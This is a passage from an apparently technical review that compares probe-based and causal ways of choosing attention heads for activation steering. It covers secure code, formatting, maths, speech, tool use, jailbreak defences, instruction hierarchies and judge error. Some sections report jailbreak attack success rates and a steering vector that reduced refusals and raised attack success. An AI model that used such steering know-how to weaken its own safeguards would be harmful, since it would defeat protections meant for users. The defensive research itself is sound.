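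The correctness figures are also uncertain. GPT-4.1 agreed with one of the paper's authors on 467 of 500 answers, which is good agreement but still leaves about three disagreements in every 51 answers. Yan and Yao also ran the benchmark's unit tests for the three types that have them. On code injection, 43.1% of the unsteered answers passed the tests, while GPT-4.1 accepted only 25.5%. They report test results only for the unsteered model and their final method, so the comparison of selectors relies on GPT-4.1 alone to judge correctness.

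### Unequal settings

Yan and Yao chose each selector's number of heads and steering strength on the test questions, taking the setting with the best joint score. Tuning on test data makes both results look better than a developer should expect. The two selectors also never have both the same number of heads and the same strength in any row, so their vulnerability rates come from different amounts of steering. On cross-site scripting, the probe selector's best setting was 32 heads at strength 1, the weakest in the sweep, while the knockout selector used 32 heads at strength 2. Stronger steering of the probe heads might have removed more vulnerabilities but broken more code. The large gap in that row therefore shows that knockout gave a better trade-off, but not how much the choice of heads alone changed the vulnerability rate.

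Even the same strength would push different heads by different amounts. The method divides each head's vector v by the standard deviation σ of its output before adding it. Yan and Yao say that a strength of α then moves the head by about α standard deviations, but it doesn't. For a head that outputs one number, with v = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, a strength of 1 moves the output by 0.8, or 1.6 standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, it moves the output by 1.6, or 6.4 standard deviations. Because v/σ also roughly determines probe accuracy, the formula tends to push hardest on the heads that the probe selector ranks highest.

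Two of the knockout results are hard to reconcile with the stated rule for choosing settings. The joint score at knockout heads is 39.6 on path traversal and 6.5 on code injection, below the unsteered model's 48.9 and 12.5. Yet the sweep included 16 heads at strength 1, which should have changed the model only slightly. Either very mild steering at these heads lowered the joint score this much, or the table doesn't show the settings with the best joint scores. If the knockout selector had matched the unsteered model on those two types, its average would be 45.2 instead of 42.2, and it would lead.

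In an appendix, Yan and Yao repeat the tuning for only the final method, DuoSteer, using 100 held-out pairs per vulnerability type to choose the settings. Its average joint score fell from 57.9 to 55.0. Its gain over the unsteered model shrank from 17.2 to 11.0 points on certificate validation and from 4.7 to 0.9 on code injection, but didn't change on unsafe deserialization. Losses of this size could reverse the knockout selector's 6.2-point lead on certificate validation, or narrow the probe selector's leads of 7 to 11 points elsewhere. It is unknown which selector would benefit, because Yan and Yao didn't run the held-out protocol for either one with a single vector.

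The paper has little other evidence to distinguish between the selectors. Yan and Yao say that steering random heads did not reduce vulnerabilities, but they give no figures. They expected this result because a random set "almost never intersects the small causal set". However, 32 heads drawn at random from 1,024 would include, on average, one of the top 32.

They also repeated the experiments on a second model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Steering knockout heads lowered the vulnerability rate on four of the five types and left the fifth unchanged, and the joint score rose on all five. But the main table for Qwen has no results for probe-ranked heads, so it shows that steering knockout heads can work on another model, but not whether it works better than steering probe-ranked heads.

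### Adding a second vector for correctness

DuoSteer is designed to keep the safety gains from steering the heads chosen by knockout without breaking the code. It uses separate vectors to steer toward safety and correctness at the same time. To build the correctness vector, Yan and Yao collected answers that CodeQL had passed as safe and took the difference in means between the correct and incorrect ones. Because both groups had passed as safe, the vector should mostly reflect correctness. A second round of knockouts ranks heads by their effect on the model's preference for correct code. DuoSteer then applies each vector to the top heads in the corresponding ranking, with a separate strength for each vector. Heads selected from both rankings receive both vectors.

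DuoSteer recovered much of the lost correctness. On code injection, the share of correct answers rose from 9.8% with safety steering alone to 27.5%, slightly above the unsteered model. On unsafe deserialization, it rose from 54.9% to 94.1%, and CodeQL found no vulnerabilities. The exception was path traversal, where DuoSteer's joint score was 43.0, lower than the unsteered model's 48.9 and the 50.6 from a single safety vector at probe heads.

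Yan and Yao argue that DuoSteer works because safety and correctness depend on largely different heads. They support this with a test in which a single vector, running from vulnerable, incorrect code to safe, correct code, did worse than DuoSteer on every vulnerability type. But a single vector also gives the developer only one strength to adjust, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of using separate heads. The safety and correctness lists also overlapped considerably where DuoSteer gained most. On unsafe deserialization they shared 25 of 64 heads, while two random sets of 64 from the same 256 would share about 16. On cross-site scripting they shared 10 of 32, compared with about 4 by chance. DuoSteer's gains may come more from having a second vector with its own strength than from keeping the heads separate.

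DuoSteer's success also isn't evidence that knockout is the better selector. DuoSteer uses knockout to choose the heads for both vectors, but Yan and Yao compare it with single-vector steering, so any improvement could come from the second vector and the extra strength setting rather than the choice of heads. Comparing the selectors would require placing the same two vectors at probe-ranked heads and tuning them equally well. Probe heads usually preserved correctness better with one vector, so they might benefit less from a second.

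## Whether better probe scores go with stronger steering

A probe ranking is useful only if heads with more accurate probes tend to have larger effects when steered. In the secure-code experiments, probe rank and causal effect were almost unrelated. Researchers have examined this relation in formatting rules, mathematics, speech recognition and tool use, and the results are mostly unfavorable to probes. But only some of these studies choose between heads. Others choose between layers or compare steering directions at one fixed place, and probes could fail at those tasks and still rank heads well.

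### Perfect scores for most of the heads

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ITI on five simple formatting rules: write only in lowercase, answer in one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, or end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". To make the contrastive pairs, they took 100 questions and added the rule as an instruction to one copy of each. They recorded activations just before the model began to answer, then steered the model on 200 other questions without the instruction. An answer counted as a success if it followed the rule, was coherent and addressed the question.

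The probes' task was easy because every positive prompt for a given rule ended with the same instruction. A probe could succeed on any head that carried some trace of those words. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, and for each of the five rules, probes on more than half of them classified all 40 validation examples correctly. For "Hope this helps!", 650 heads had perfect probes. ITI steered only 48 heads, so which of the 650 it used depended on how the software broke ties. A program that keeps tied heads in their stored order, for example, could take all 48 from a few neighbouring layers.

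More validation examples would break some of the ties. Forty examples allow only 41 different scores, and a probe that is right 93% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all 40 right. But if hundreds of probes are close to perfect, their ranking on a larger sample would depend on tiny differences in accuracy. A measure with no ceiling, such as the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, would give a clearer order, though it would still measure only how readable the property is.

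Steering the 48 heads never produced the required ending. This is only weak evidence against the probe selector, because every steering method in the benchmark scored 0% on that rule, on all three models. The lowercase rule is a better test because some steering methods could make the model follow it. Four methods that steer a whole layer scored between 82% and 89.5%, while ITI scored 0%, even though 745 heads had perfect probes. The best of the four methods used a linear probe's weights as its steering direction, so a probe trained on these easy examples can still find a direction that controls the model.

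ITI was the only method in the benchmark that steered heads. The benchmark didn't test a second set of 48 heads, chosen at random or by patching, so it is unclear whether the ranking picked the wrong heads or whether no set of 48 would have been enough.

ITI did better on one of the other tasks, deciding when to use a tool. It raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 38.7% to 44.8%, about as much as a difference-in-means vector added to a whole layer. In the task closest to safety, models judged whether an agent's next command was safe. ITI left Qwen's accuracy on this task unchanged at 37.2% and lowered Gemma's from 33.8% to 29.3%. Cai and colleagues published the counts of perfect heads only for the formatting rules, so it is unclear whether ties explain these results.

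*CORAL* had the opposite problem, because no single head carried much of the signal about calibration. Steering a few dozen of the model's hundreds of heads would probably affect only a small part of that signal, even if the probes ranked the heads perfectly.

### Probe-selected heads on mathematics

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) compared the probe selector with a ranking based on the model's output. They asked three models to answer mathematics problems without showing any working, and recorded every head's output at the end of the prompt. Each head's steering direction ran from its average output on problems the model got wrong to its average on problems it got right.

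COMPASS scores a head by applying direct logit attribution to the planned push:

score = u · (Qσv)

Here v is the steering direction scaled to length 1, and σ and Q are defined as before. The vector u points toward first tokens that are more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. COMPASS steers the eight highest-scoring heads within a band of late layers. The ITI baseline also steers eight heads, using the same kind of direction, but selects the heads with the most accurate probes anywhere in the model.

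The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of problems.

| Model | Problems | No steering | Probe heads | COMPASS heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
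| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

Steering COMPASS heads helped in all nine cases, while steering probe heads helped in one and did harm in eight, often severely. (The paper's text puts Llama's unsteered score on MATH-500 at 40.8%, slightly below the 42.4% in its table.)

The two sets of heads differ in layer as well as in ranking method, and a control experiment suggests that layer matters more. Dutta and colleagues picked eight heads at random from the late band and steered them on MATH-500 with the same strength and type of direction. Llama scored 41.1%, compared with 45.0% for COMPASS heads in the same experiment and 23.6% for probe heads. Random late-layer heads account for 17.5 of the 21.4 points between COMPASS heads and probe heads. Ranking the heads within those layers added only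 3.9 points, which could be due to chance, since with 500 problems each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The most useful missing experiment would be to steer the eight late-layer heads whose probes are most accurate.

Steering strength may explain some of the harm. The table reports ITI's best result across strengths from 8 to 32. A strength of zero would have left accuracy unchanged, so a result far below the unsteered score means that even the weakest setting was too strong for those heads. Weaker steering might have helped. Dutta and colleagues matched the total size of the intervention when comparing bands of layers, but not when comparing ITI with COMPASS.

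Other controls show that steering COMPASS heads has a real effect. In one experiment on GSM8K, Llama's accuracy was 65.0% without steering, 82.9% with steering, and 46.8% with steering in the reverse direction. Steering only the top-ranked head raised accuracy to 75.1%, more than half the gain from steering all eight.

The task also suits this kind of score unusually well. Correct answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total milk collected", while wrong ones often began with a dollar sign. The score is therefore higher for heads that push the model to start a worked solution, even though the prompt called for a direct answer. Llama's average answer on GSM8K grew from 93 to 143 tokens. Refusals also tend to show in the first few words, so a similar score might work for them. Dutta and colleagues don't report what happens if the answer is started with "To" and the model continues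 without steering. That test would show how much of the gain depends on steering heads.

They call the selected heads causal, but they compute the score without intervening on the model, and they found it reliable only for comparing heads in the same layer. To choose between bands of layers, they steered the model on 300 separate problems and kept the band and steering strength that gave the most correct answers. If the choice of layers explains most of the advantage over ITI, this direct test of steering probably contributed more than the score did.

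### Layers in speech recognition

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied speech recognition models that make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. They tried to reduce the errors by shifting a whole layer's activations toward those of a group with fewer errors. For each layer, they measured how accurately a probe identified the speaker's group and compared this with the largest reduction in errors at any steering strength.

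In the Whisper model, the rank correlation between probe score and steering strength for recorded sex or gender was 0.004 with difference-in-means vectors and −0.29 with probe directions. In the HuBERT model, the correlation for age was 0.64 with difference-in-means vectors, and 0.51 with probe directions on a second collection of recordings. HuBERT's best layer for age was 13 for probing and 12 for steering. In Whisper, with difference-in-means vectors, the best layer was 9 for probing and 23 for steering. A developer who relied on probes would therefore have chosen a good layer for steering HuBERT but a poor one for steering Whisper.

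One possible reason is that sex was much easier to predict than age. The best probe for sex in Whisper scored 0.941 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the best HuBERT probe for five age groups scored 0.375, against about 0.2 for guessing. If the probes are nearly perfect at most layers, ranking the layers by probe score gives little information, as with the formatting rules. But Whisper also had less room to improve, because its error rates for men and women differed by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points between teenagers and people in their forties for HuBERT.

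The weak correlations may also reflect measurement noise. Bourrel and colleagues retested 22 settings, most of them chosen because they had looked promising, and none cut a group's error rate by as much as 0.7 points. When the true differences between layers are this small, random variation can hide a relation between probing and steering. With 25 positions in each model, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so the result for Whisper is compatible with a modest positive or negative relation.

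Their clearest example of the difference between reading a feature and controlling it comes from a third model, Wav2Vec2. When they steered recordings of men along a probe's male-to-female direction, the next layer's probe classed 99.9% of them as female, up from 8%. The error rate didn't fall, and by the last layer the share classed as female was about 40% with or without steering. A second probe is therefore a poor way to check whether steering has worked, because later layers can undo the change before it affects the output.

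### Directions that read well and steer badly

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) compared steering directions while keeping the layer and the point in the text fixed. Llama-3.1-70B solved mathematics problems in steps, each under a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code". To make the model use code less often, Chen and colleagues steered one layer when it was about to write a heading. They gave all the directions the same length and tested them on 200 new problems. The AUC in the table is for distinguishing "Code" headings from "Reasoning" headings.

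| Direction | AUC | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Difference in means, adjusted for noise | 0.961 | 0.405 |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

The probe separated the headings perfectly, but steering along its direction left about five times as many tool calls as steering along the difference in means. Among the three directions built from correctly labelled data, those that separated the headings better steered less strongly. Separation was still relevant, since the two directions that separated the headings worst also steered worst. The comparison includes no result without steering, so the random direction serves as the baseline. Relative to that baseline, the difference in means removed 1.445 calls per problem and the probe removed 0.445.

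A small example shows how one direction can classify better than another but steer less effectively. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers with independent, bell-shaped noise. The class averages differ by 1 on the first number, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.1 on the second, where it has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best linear probe weights each number by its gap divided by its variance, so it gives the second number ten times the weight of the first. Its accuracy is 76%, compared with 69% for the difference in means. But if later layers use only the first number, a push along the difference in means has ten times the effect of an equally long push along the probe's direction. The adjusted vector in the table makes part of the same correction for noise, which is consistent with its place between the other two.

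Probe directions sometimes steer better than the difference in means. In *RealControlBench*, whole-layer steering along probe weights had slightly higher average success on the formatting rules for Qwen (39.3% against 38.0%) and Llama (28.0% against 26.4%), but lower success for Gemma (30.3% against 33.4%).

Shafran and Geva offer a more general explanation. They found that capacity, the output's sensitivity to movement in a given direction, was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions. Difference-in-means vectors had 26% more capacity than probe directions of the same length. To build their restricted probes, they averaged the sensitivities over many texts, kept the 128 most influential directions and trained each probe only within those. As on Llama and Gemma, this improved steering, raising median scores by 57% on Qwen and 23% on Mistral. So the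 ordinary probes relied partly on directions of little use for steering, and finding the useful ones required gradients from the model's output.

These findings don't rule out using probes to choose heads. ITI's usual version uses its probes only to rank heads and steers along the difference in means, so a poor probe direction doesn't affect the steering. Neither the tool-use study nor Shafran and Geva's study tested individual heads.

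### Whether a harder probe task would help

Cai and colleagues suggest two ways to fix the tied scores, but test neither. One is to train probes on harder examples that don't reveal the answer through wording or format. The other is to choose heads by the measured effect of steering them on held-out data, which would turn the probe selector into a causal one.

The mathematics experiments give some indirect evidence on harder tasks. There, the probe predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly, so it can't succeed by spotting an added instruction. Steering the heads with the best probes still usually lowered accuracy. ITI, however, worked well on TruthfulQA, where its best probe was only 83.3% accurate. A harder task spreads out the scores, so the ranking no longer depends on ties, but the top-ranked heads may still have little effect on the output.

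Held-out data helps only if the probes can't use the same shortcut on it. The 40 examples in *RealControlBench* were a validation set, but they contained the same added instruction as the training examples. It would be better to train the probes on one wording and test them on another, or to add an unrelated instruction to the negative prompts so that the probes couldn't rely on an instruction being present.

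Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on steering directions in Llama-3.1-8B. A vector built from text with headings cut tool calls by 93% when the model used the same format. It cut them by 64% when the model wrote its actions as structured data without headings, so it had captured more than the heading itself. A vector built from the structured format cut calls by only 15.5% when the model used headings. Testing in only one direction would therefore have been misleading about how well the vectors transfer.

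If a probe ranking fails these checks, that is a good reason to try another selector, but it doesn't show which one will work. Unsuitable layers or excessive strength can ruin steering whether the heads were chosen by patching or by probes. Of the head-steering studies covered here, only *COMPASS* tested an alternative ranking, and its advantage over random heads in the same layers was small. A convincing test would compare probe and causal rankings over the same layers, include random heads, and start at strengths low enough to leave the model almost unchanged.

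## Evidence that the selector matters less than other choices

A fair comparison between probe and causal rankings might find only a small difference, because several studies suggest that the choice of heads has little influence on the result. In these studies, changing what was done to the heads, which tokens were affected or which data the method learned from often moved safety scores by 10 to 30 percentage points, while changing which heads were used often moved them by less than 5. None of the studies compared a probe ranking with a causal one, so they can't show that the two are equally good, but they do indicate how much a better selector could add in the settings they tested.

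### Locating a fact and editing it

Doubts about how much the selector matters predate most work on steering heads. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that change a fact in a language model by rewriting some of its weights. Earlier researchers had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose where to edit. They added noise to the words that name the subject so that the model no longer produced the fact, then restored its internal activations one place at a time to see where the right answer came back.

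Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not help identify which multilayer perceptron was best to edit when replacing a fact with a new one. They also tested variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In one variant, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

Defenders of causal selection can reply that editing weights differs from steering activations. A weight edit is permanent and affects every input that uses those weights. Steering changes an activation temporarily, as patching does, and the difference-in-means vector is the average displacement that patching tests. A patching score should therefore predict the effect of steering better than the effect of a weight edit.

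This reply is good for activation patching combined with mild steering but weak for knockout, which tests a change that the developer doesn't intend to make. A location experiment is much better evidence about interventions that resemble it than about others. Quirke's clock-arithmetic heads support this distinction, because they were necessary to the model but patching the most important one gave no special control.

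### Learning the heads and the change together

If the best heads depend on the intervention, it should help to choose both at once. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, tested this in a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The defence multiplies a head's output by a positive number:

z′ = a·z

A small learned function computes each head's multiplier from the head's query, so it can vary by prompt and token. The multiplier stays between 0.2 and 5, and the defence applies it only while the model reads the prompt. Training first fits multipliers for every head, then learns which 20% of heads to keep while still adjusting the multipliers, and finally refines the multipliers for those heads.

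Obidov and colleagues trained the defence on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts for each of five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They tested each model on 2,115 harmful prompts covering nine kinds of attack, and measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models.

| Heads changed | Multiplier | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts refused |
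|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.2 | 8.6 |
| 20%, learned with the multipliers | Depends on the prompt | 96.6 | 10.1 |
| 20%, chosen by ASGuard's method | Depends on the prompt | 94.7 | Not reported |
| 20%, chosen before the multipliers | Depends on the prompt | 92.7 | 14.4 |
| All | Depends on the prompt | 92.3 | Not reported |
| 20%, learned with the multipliers | Fixed | 82.9 | 11.4 |
| 20%, chosen before the multipliers | Fixed | 80.8 | 11.0 |

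Scaling every head, without any selection, achieved 21 of the 25 points gained by the full method. Letting the multiplier depend on the prompt added 13.7 points when the heads were learned jointly, while learning the heads jointly rather than choosing them beforehand added only 3.9. The multiplier mattered more than joint learning on all five models, and the gap was largest on OpenChat-3.5, where using a fixed multiplier lowered performance by 35 points.

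ASGuard provides an even more direct comparison. It is an earlier defence that picks vulnerable heads and then learns a fixed multiplier for each number in their outputs. The complete ASGuard defence rejected 79.5% of attacks with the same 30 training prompts. Keeping its selection method but replacing its scaling with AttentionSwitch's raised this to 94.7%. Replacing the selection method as well added only 1.9 points. (Part of the first gain could come from a change in the number of heads, since Obidov and colleagues don't say how many the complete ASGuard defence used.)

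Choices unrelated to the selector made as much difference as this last step. Using 120 training prompts instead of 30 added 2.5 points, and taking all the harmful training prompts from human-written jailbreaks added 1.7. The exact heads also seem partly interchangeable. Any two of three training runs with different random seeds shared 71% to 79% of their heads, depending on the model, but rejection rates hardly changed.

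One good reply to this reading is that percentage points understate differences near 100%. Replacing ASGuard's heads with the jointly learned ones cut the share of successful attacks from 5.3% to 3.4%, a drop of about a third. With 120 training prompts, scaling the learned 20% of heads instead of all of them cut the share from 3.3% to 0.95%. These differences would matter to a developer whose model faces millions of attacks.

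The other reply is that the main effect of a poor selector may be extra refusals of harmless requests. With prompt-dependent multipliers, choosing the heads beforehand raised over-refusal by 5.8 points over the undefended models, while learning them jointly raised it by only 1.4, a gap of more than three standard errors.

The small gap between selectors is also close to the limits of the measurement. WildGuard, the automated judge, disagreed with a human annotator on 3.9% of the harmful prompts they both rated, twice the gap between ASGuard's heads and the learned ones. When those two versions gave different results, the learned heads were right 80% of the time. If the 80% covers all 10,575 test prompts, the two versions disagreed on only about 330 of them.

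AttentionSwitch selects heads by optimising the final behaviour, and its experiment compares this joint learning with ASGuard's separate selector. Obidov and colleagues describe ASGuard's heads as vulnerable to jailbreaks but don't say whether ASGuard finds them by intervention or from recorded activations, so the result isn't evidence for or against causal selection in general.

### When the change can make up for the choice of heads

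Selection may have added so little to AttentionSwitch because the method's multipliers are trained. When the defence scales all heads, training can leave a useless head's multiplier near 1, which has almost the same effect as not selecting that head. Training therefore does some of the selection. A fixed difference-in-means vector isn't adjusted in this way, so it steers every selected head whether or not that helps.

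Selection matters more in studies that use fixed vectors. In the ITI experiments, steering every head gained less than half as much as steering only the top ones. In Wang and colleagues' toxicity experiment, steering random heads reduced toxicity only about a tenth as much as steering heads chosen by a probe. This fits the theory's prediction that the choice of heads matters less when the intervention is trained.

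Scaling also calls for a different causal score. To first order, multiplying a head's output by a changes the behaviour measure M by

(a − 1) · ∇M(z) · z

which is gradient times activation multiplied by a − 1. This score is a poor guide to adding a vector, but it is the right first-order score for scaling. A selector that loses in an additive steering experiment could therefore win when the developer scales heads.

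### Selected, random and all heads in an instruction hierarchy

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* introduces a second scaling method, V-Steer, which gives similar results without any training. V-Steer makes a model follow the developer's system instruction when a user's instruction conflicts with it. For each prompt token, an attention head stores a value vector, which holds the content that later tokens can copy. V-Steer multiplies the value vectors of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's conflicting instruction by 0.25. It does this only in heads where, according to direct logit attribution, the user's instruction contributes more to the next token than the system instruction does.

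Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in 7% to 11% of cases across four versions of the test. Steering the selected heads raised this to between 79% and 86%. Steering every head did slightly better on all four versions, by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. The selector's benefit was again fewer side effects, with outputs collapsing into repetition 0.02% of the time with selected heads and 0.29% with all heads.

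The paper also compared its selector, direct logit attribution, with a gradient-based score, random heads and the heads its rule excludes. Direct logit attribution matched or beat all of them and had the lowest collapse rate. The paper didn't include a probe baseline, so the comparison can't show how well a probe ranking would have done.

V-Steer's selection rule doesn't quite match its own edit, which is one reason to doubt that the exact choice of heads matters much here. Let A and B be the amounts that the system's and the user's instructions contribute, through one head, to the score of the token the model was about to write. The edit changes that score directly by

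2.5A − 0.75B

When the user's instruction is winning, V-Steer needs to lower this score. The rule selects heads where B is greater than A, allowing for a small margin. But with A = 0.4 and B = 0.5, the edit raises the score by 0.625. If both contributions are positive, the edit lowers the score along the direct path only for heads where B is more than about 3.3 times A. V-Steer works well without checking this condition, perhaps because few selected heads fail it or because their indirect effects compensate.

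The choice of which tokens to edit had much larger effects. V-Steer normally edits only the words that state each conflicting rule. A simpler variant edits the entire system and user messages, which lowered Llama's accuracy from 79.2% to 49.0% on one version of the test. On IHEval, a broader benchmark of conflicting instructions, the simpler variant lowered Llama's task execution score from 40.3% to 10.0% but raised its safety score from 39.1% to 61.5%. Both variants use the same rule to select heads, although changing the tokens can also change which heads the rule selects.

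Steering strength also mattered. When steering covered whole messages, multiplying the user's value vectors by 0.25 gave 82.9% compliance with the system instruction but lowered Llama's MMLU score from 66.1% to 57.6%. Multiplying them by 0.75 gave 60.6% compliance and an MMLU score of 64.2%. In a comparison of selectors, a poor fixed choice of tokens or strength could easily hide a difference of a few points.

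The type of operation also mattered. Rescaling attention weights instead of value vectors reached 58% to 79% accuracy with the same tuning budget. It trailed V-Steer in every setting, whether applied to the selected heads or to all heads.

### Different parts of the model, one shared pathway

Selectors may also matter less because different parts of a transformer can have the same effect on the residual stream. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from training models to respond the same way to a plain prompt and to a version with misleading context. Three of the training methods matched the model's internal state on the two prompts, either in the residual stream, in the multilayer perceptrons or in each head's attention pattern. A fourth trained the model to write the answer it had given to the plain prompt.

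In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the three internal methods shifted activations in closely related directions, although each had trained on a different part of the network. Blocking the shift in the residual stream at any of the middle layers removed almost the entire effect of all four methods. Gautam and colleagues also looked at questions where the original model accepted a user's wrong suggestion and an internally trained model did not. Copying one middle-layer activation from the trained model into the original recovered 78% of the improvement.

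If many heads contribute to one direction in the residual stream, steering several different sets of heads could have much the same effect. That would fit the overlapping sets that Nam and colleagues found with causal head gating. Gautam and colleagues' result supports this explanation only indirectly, because they trained small weight adjustments throughout the model.

The training objective could matter more than the part of the model being trained. In conversations where a user rejected every answer, training on the output almost eliminated frustrated-sounding replies, while all three internal methods made them more common. Location also mattered. On a test of agreement with users' wrong suggestions, where an untrained model scores 1 and lower is better, matching attention patterns gave 0.019 and matching the multilayer perceptrons gave 0.19.

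### When steering has almost no effect

The difference between two selectors should also be compared with what other safety methods achieve. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested steering against direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They gave every method the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers and ran them on three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

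On one jailbreak, the attack success rate was 41.1% without added protection, 40.9% with probe-based steering and 2.7% with DPO. On a second, the rates were 28.8%, 28.9% and 1.7%. However, DPO raised over-refusal from 20.5% to 27.7%, and its protection weakened after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. The first attack then succeeded 43.6% of the time with DPO, compared with 73.5% for both the unprotected and the probe-steered models.

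These results provide almost no evidence about selecting heads. Guan and colleagues describe their probe method as following ITI, but they don't describe any selection of heads. The method adds a single direction of length 1 at one layer, so a better ranking of heads could not have changed the outcome.

Guan and colleagues varied the layer and strength of probe steering on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Attack success stayed between 36.2% and 40.2% in all 16 settings, compared with 37.2% without steering. With 500 harmful prompts per setting, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of this variation could be chance. Two selectors compared using such a weak intervention would probably tie even if one had found much better heads.

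The steering direction could be a bigger problem than where it is applied. When Guan and colleagues steered a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B along the difference in means from unsafe to safe answers, attack success rose from 38.8% to 61.8% at the highest strength, and over-refusal fell from 11.5% to 2.0%. The vector made the model refuse less, possibly because many of the safe answers in the data were helpful replies rather than refusals. A selector that found the heads most responsive to such a vector might make the model even less safe.

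Data quality made a large difference to DPO. On the smallest model, training on 5,000 ordinary preference pairs lowered the second attack's success rate from 34.9% to 25.0%. Training on the 5,406 pairs that Guan and colleagues had filtered to contain one safe and one unsafe answer each lowered it to 0.3%. With probe steering, the rate stayed between 34.0% and 35.3% for both kinds of data, regardless of the number of pairs.

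DPO's advantage depends on having enough data. With only 200 filtered pairs, the second attack succeeded 33.5% of the time after DPO and 27.4% of the time with a more flexible form of steering. That form of steering trains a small network to move activations from unsafe toward safe values, so the change it makes can vary with the prompt, as AttentionSwitch's multipliers do.

Interventions on heads can also compete with training when data are scarce. In Obidov and colleagues' experiments, models given standard safety fine-tuning on 30 examples rejected 96.1% of attacks, about as many as with AttentionSwitch. But the fine-tuned models gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary requests, compared with 97.7% for AttentionSwitch. The weak results for probe steering therefore reflect a particular direction, layer and strength, and don't show that changing a model's internal activations is ineffective.

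## What one benchmark and one judge can establish

Most of the comparisons described so far used a few models, one benchmark per behaviour and one automated judge. A study this narrow can still show that one selector beats the other for that model, data, steering method and measure, provided it changes only the heads, tunes both selectors fairly on separate data and tests enough prompts. Such a result is enough to establish the existence claim and to refute any universal claim it contradicts. For example, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' experiments contradict the claim that scores based on interventions always pick better heads than probes do. Steering succeeded 26% of the time on average with heads chosen by knockout, against 34% with heads chosen by probes.

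But one narrow study can't estimate how the difference varies across the things it held fixed. The lead it measures is a sum:

measured lead = average lead + effect of this model + effect of this benchmark + effect of this judge + chance variation between prompts

Testing more prompts shrinks only the last term. Data from one model, one benchmark and one judge can't separate the three effects from the average lead.

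The data used to build the steering vector is also held fixed, and it can matter a lot. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built refusal vectors for one model, Tülu-3-8B, from seven datasets, always steering the same layer in the same way. They measured how many prompts could be flipped at some steering strength, from refusal to compliance or the reverse. The score ranged from 0.73 with the worst dataset to 0.99 with the best. A comparison of selectors using only one of these datasets could not show how much its result depended on that choice.

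### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe outputs that it labels safe. If the true unsafe rate is θ, then

measured rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose steering with one selector leaves 40% of outputs unsafe and steering with another leaves 20%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will report 42% and 26%, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. If the error rates are the same for both selectors, the judge multiplies the true gap by

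J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is 0.8 here. Errors like these make a difference harder to detect, but they can't create one or reverse it unless the judge is worse than guessing.

Judge errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between selectors. Suppose two selectors each leave 30% of outputs unsafe, but one also garbles the text. The judge wrongly flags 10% of safe outputs from both, and it catches 90% of the unsafe outputs when the text is clear but only 70% when it is garbled. The measured unsafe rates are then 34% for the clear text and 28% for the garbled text, so the selector that garbles text looks 6 points safer. Testing more prompts makes the false result look more certain. With 10,000 prompts per selector, the gap would be about nine standard errors.

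Researchers can estimate the judge's error rates from a sample with known labels and solve the equation for θ, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

θ = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / J

This recovers the 40% and 20% in the first example. In the second example, it works only with separate error rates for each selector. A researcher who measured error rates on the fluent outputs and applied them to both selectors would get 30% and 22.5%, which widens the false gap to 7.5 points.

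Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this problem when comparing two language models on exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying the same judge error rates to both models there produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign.

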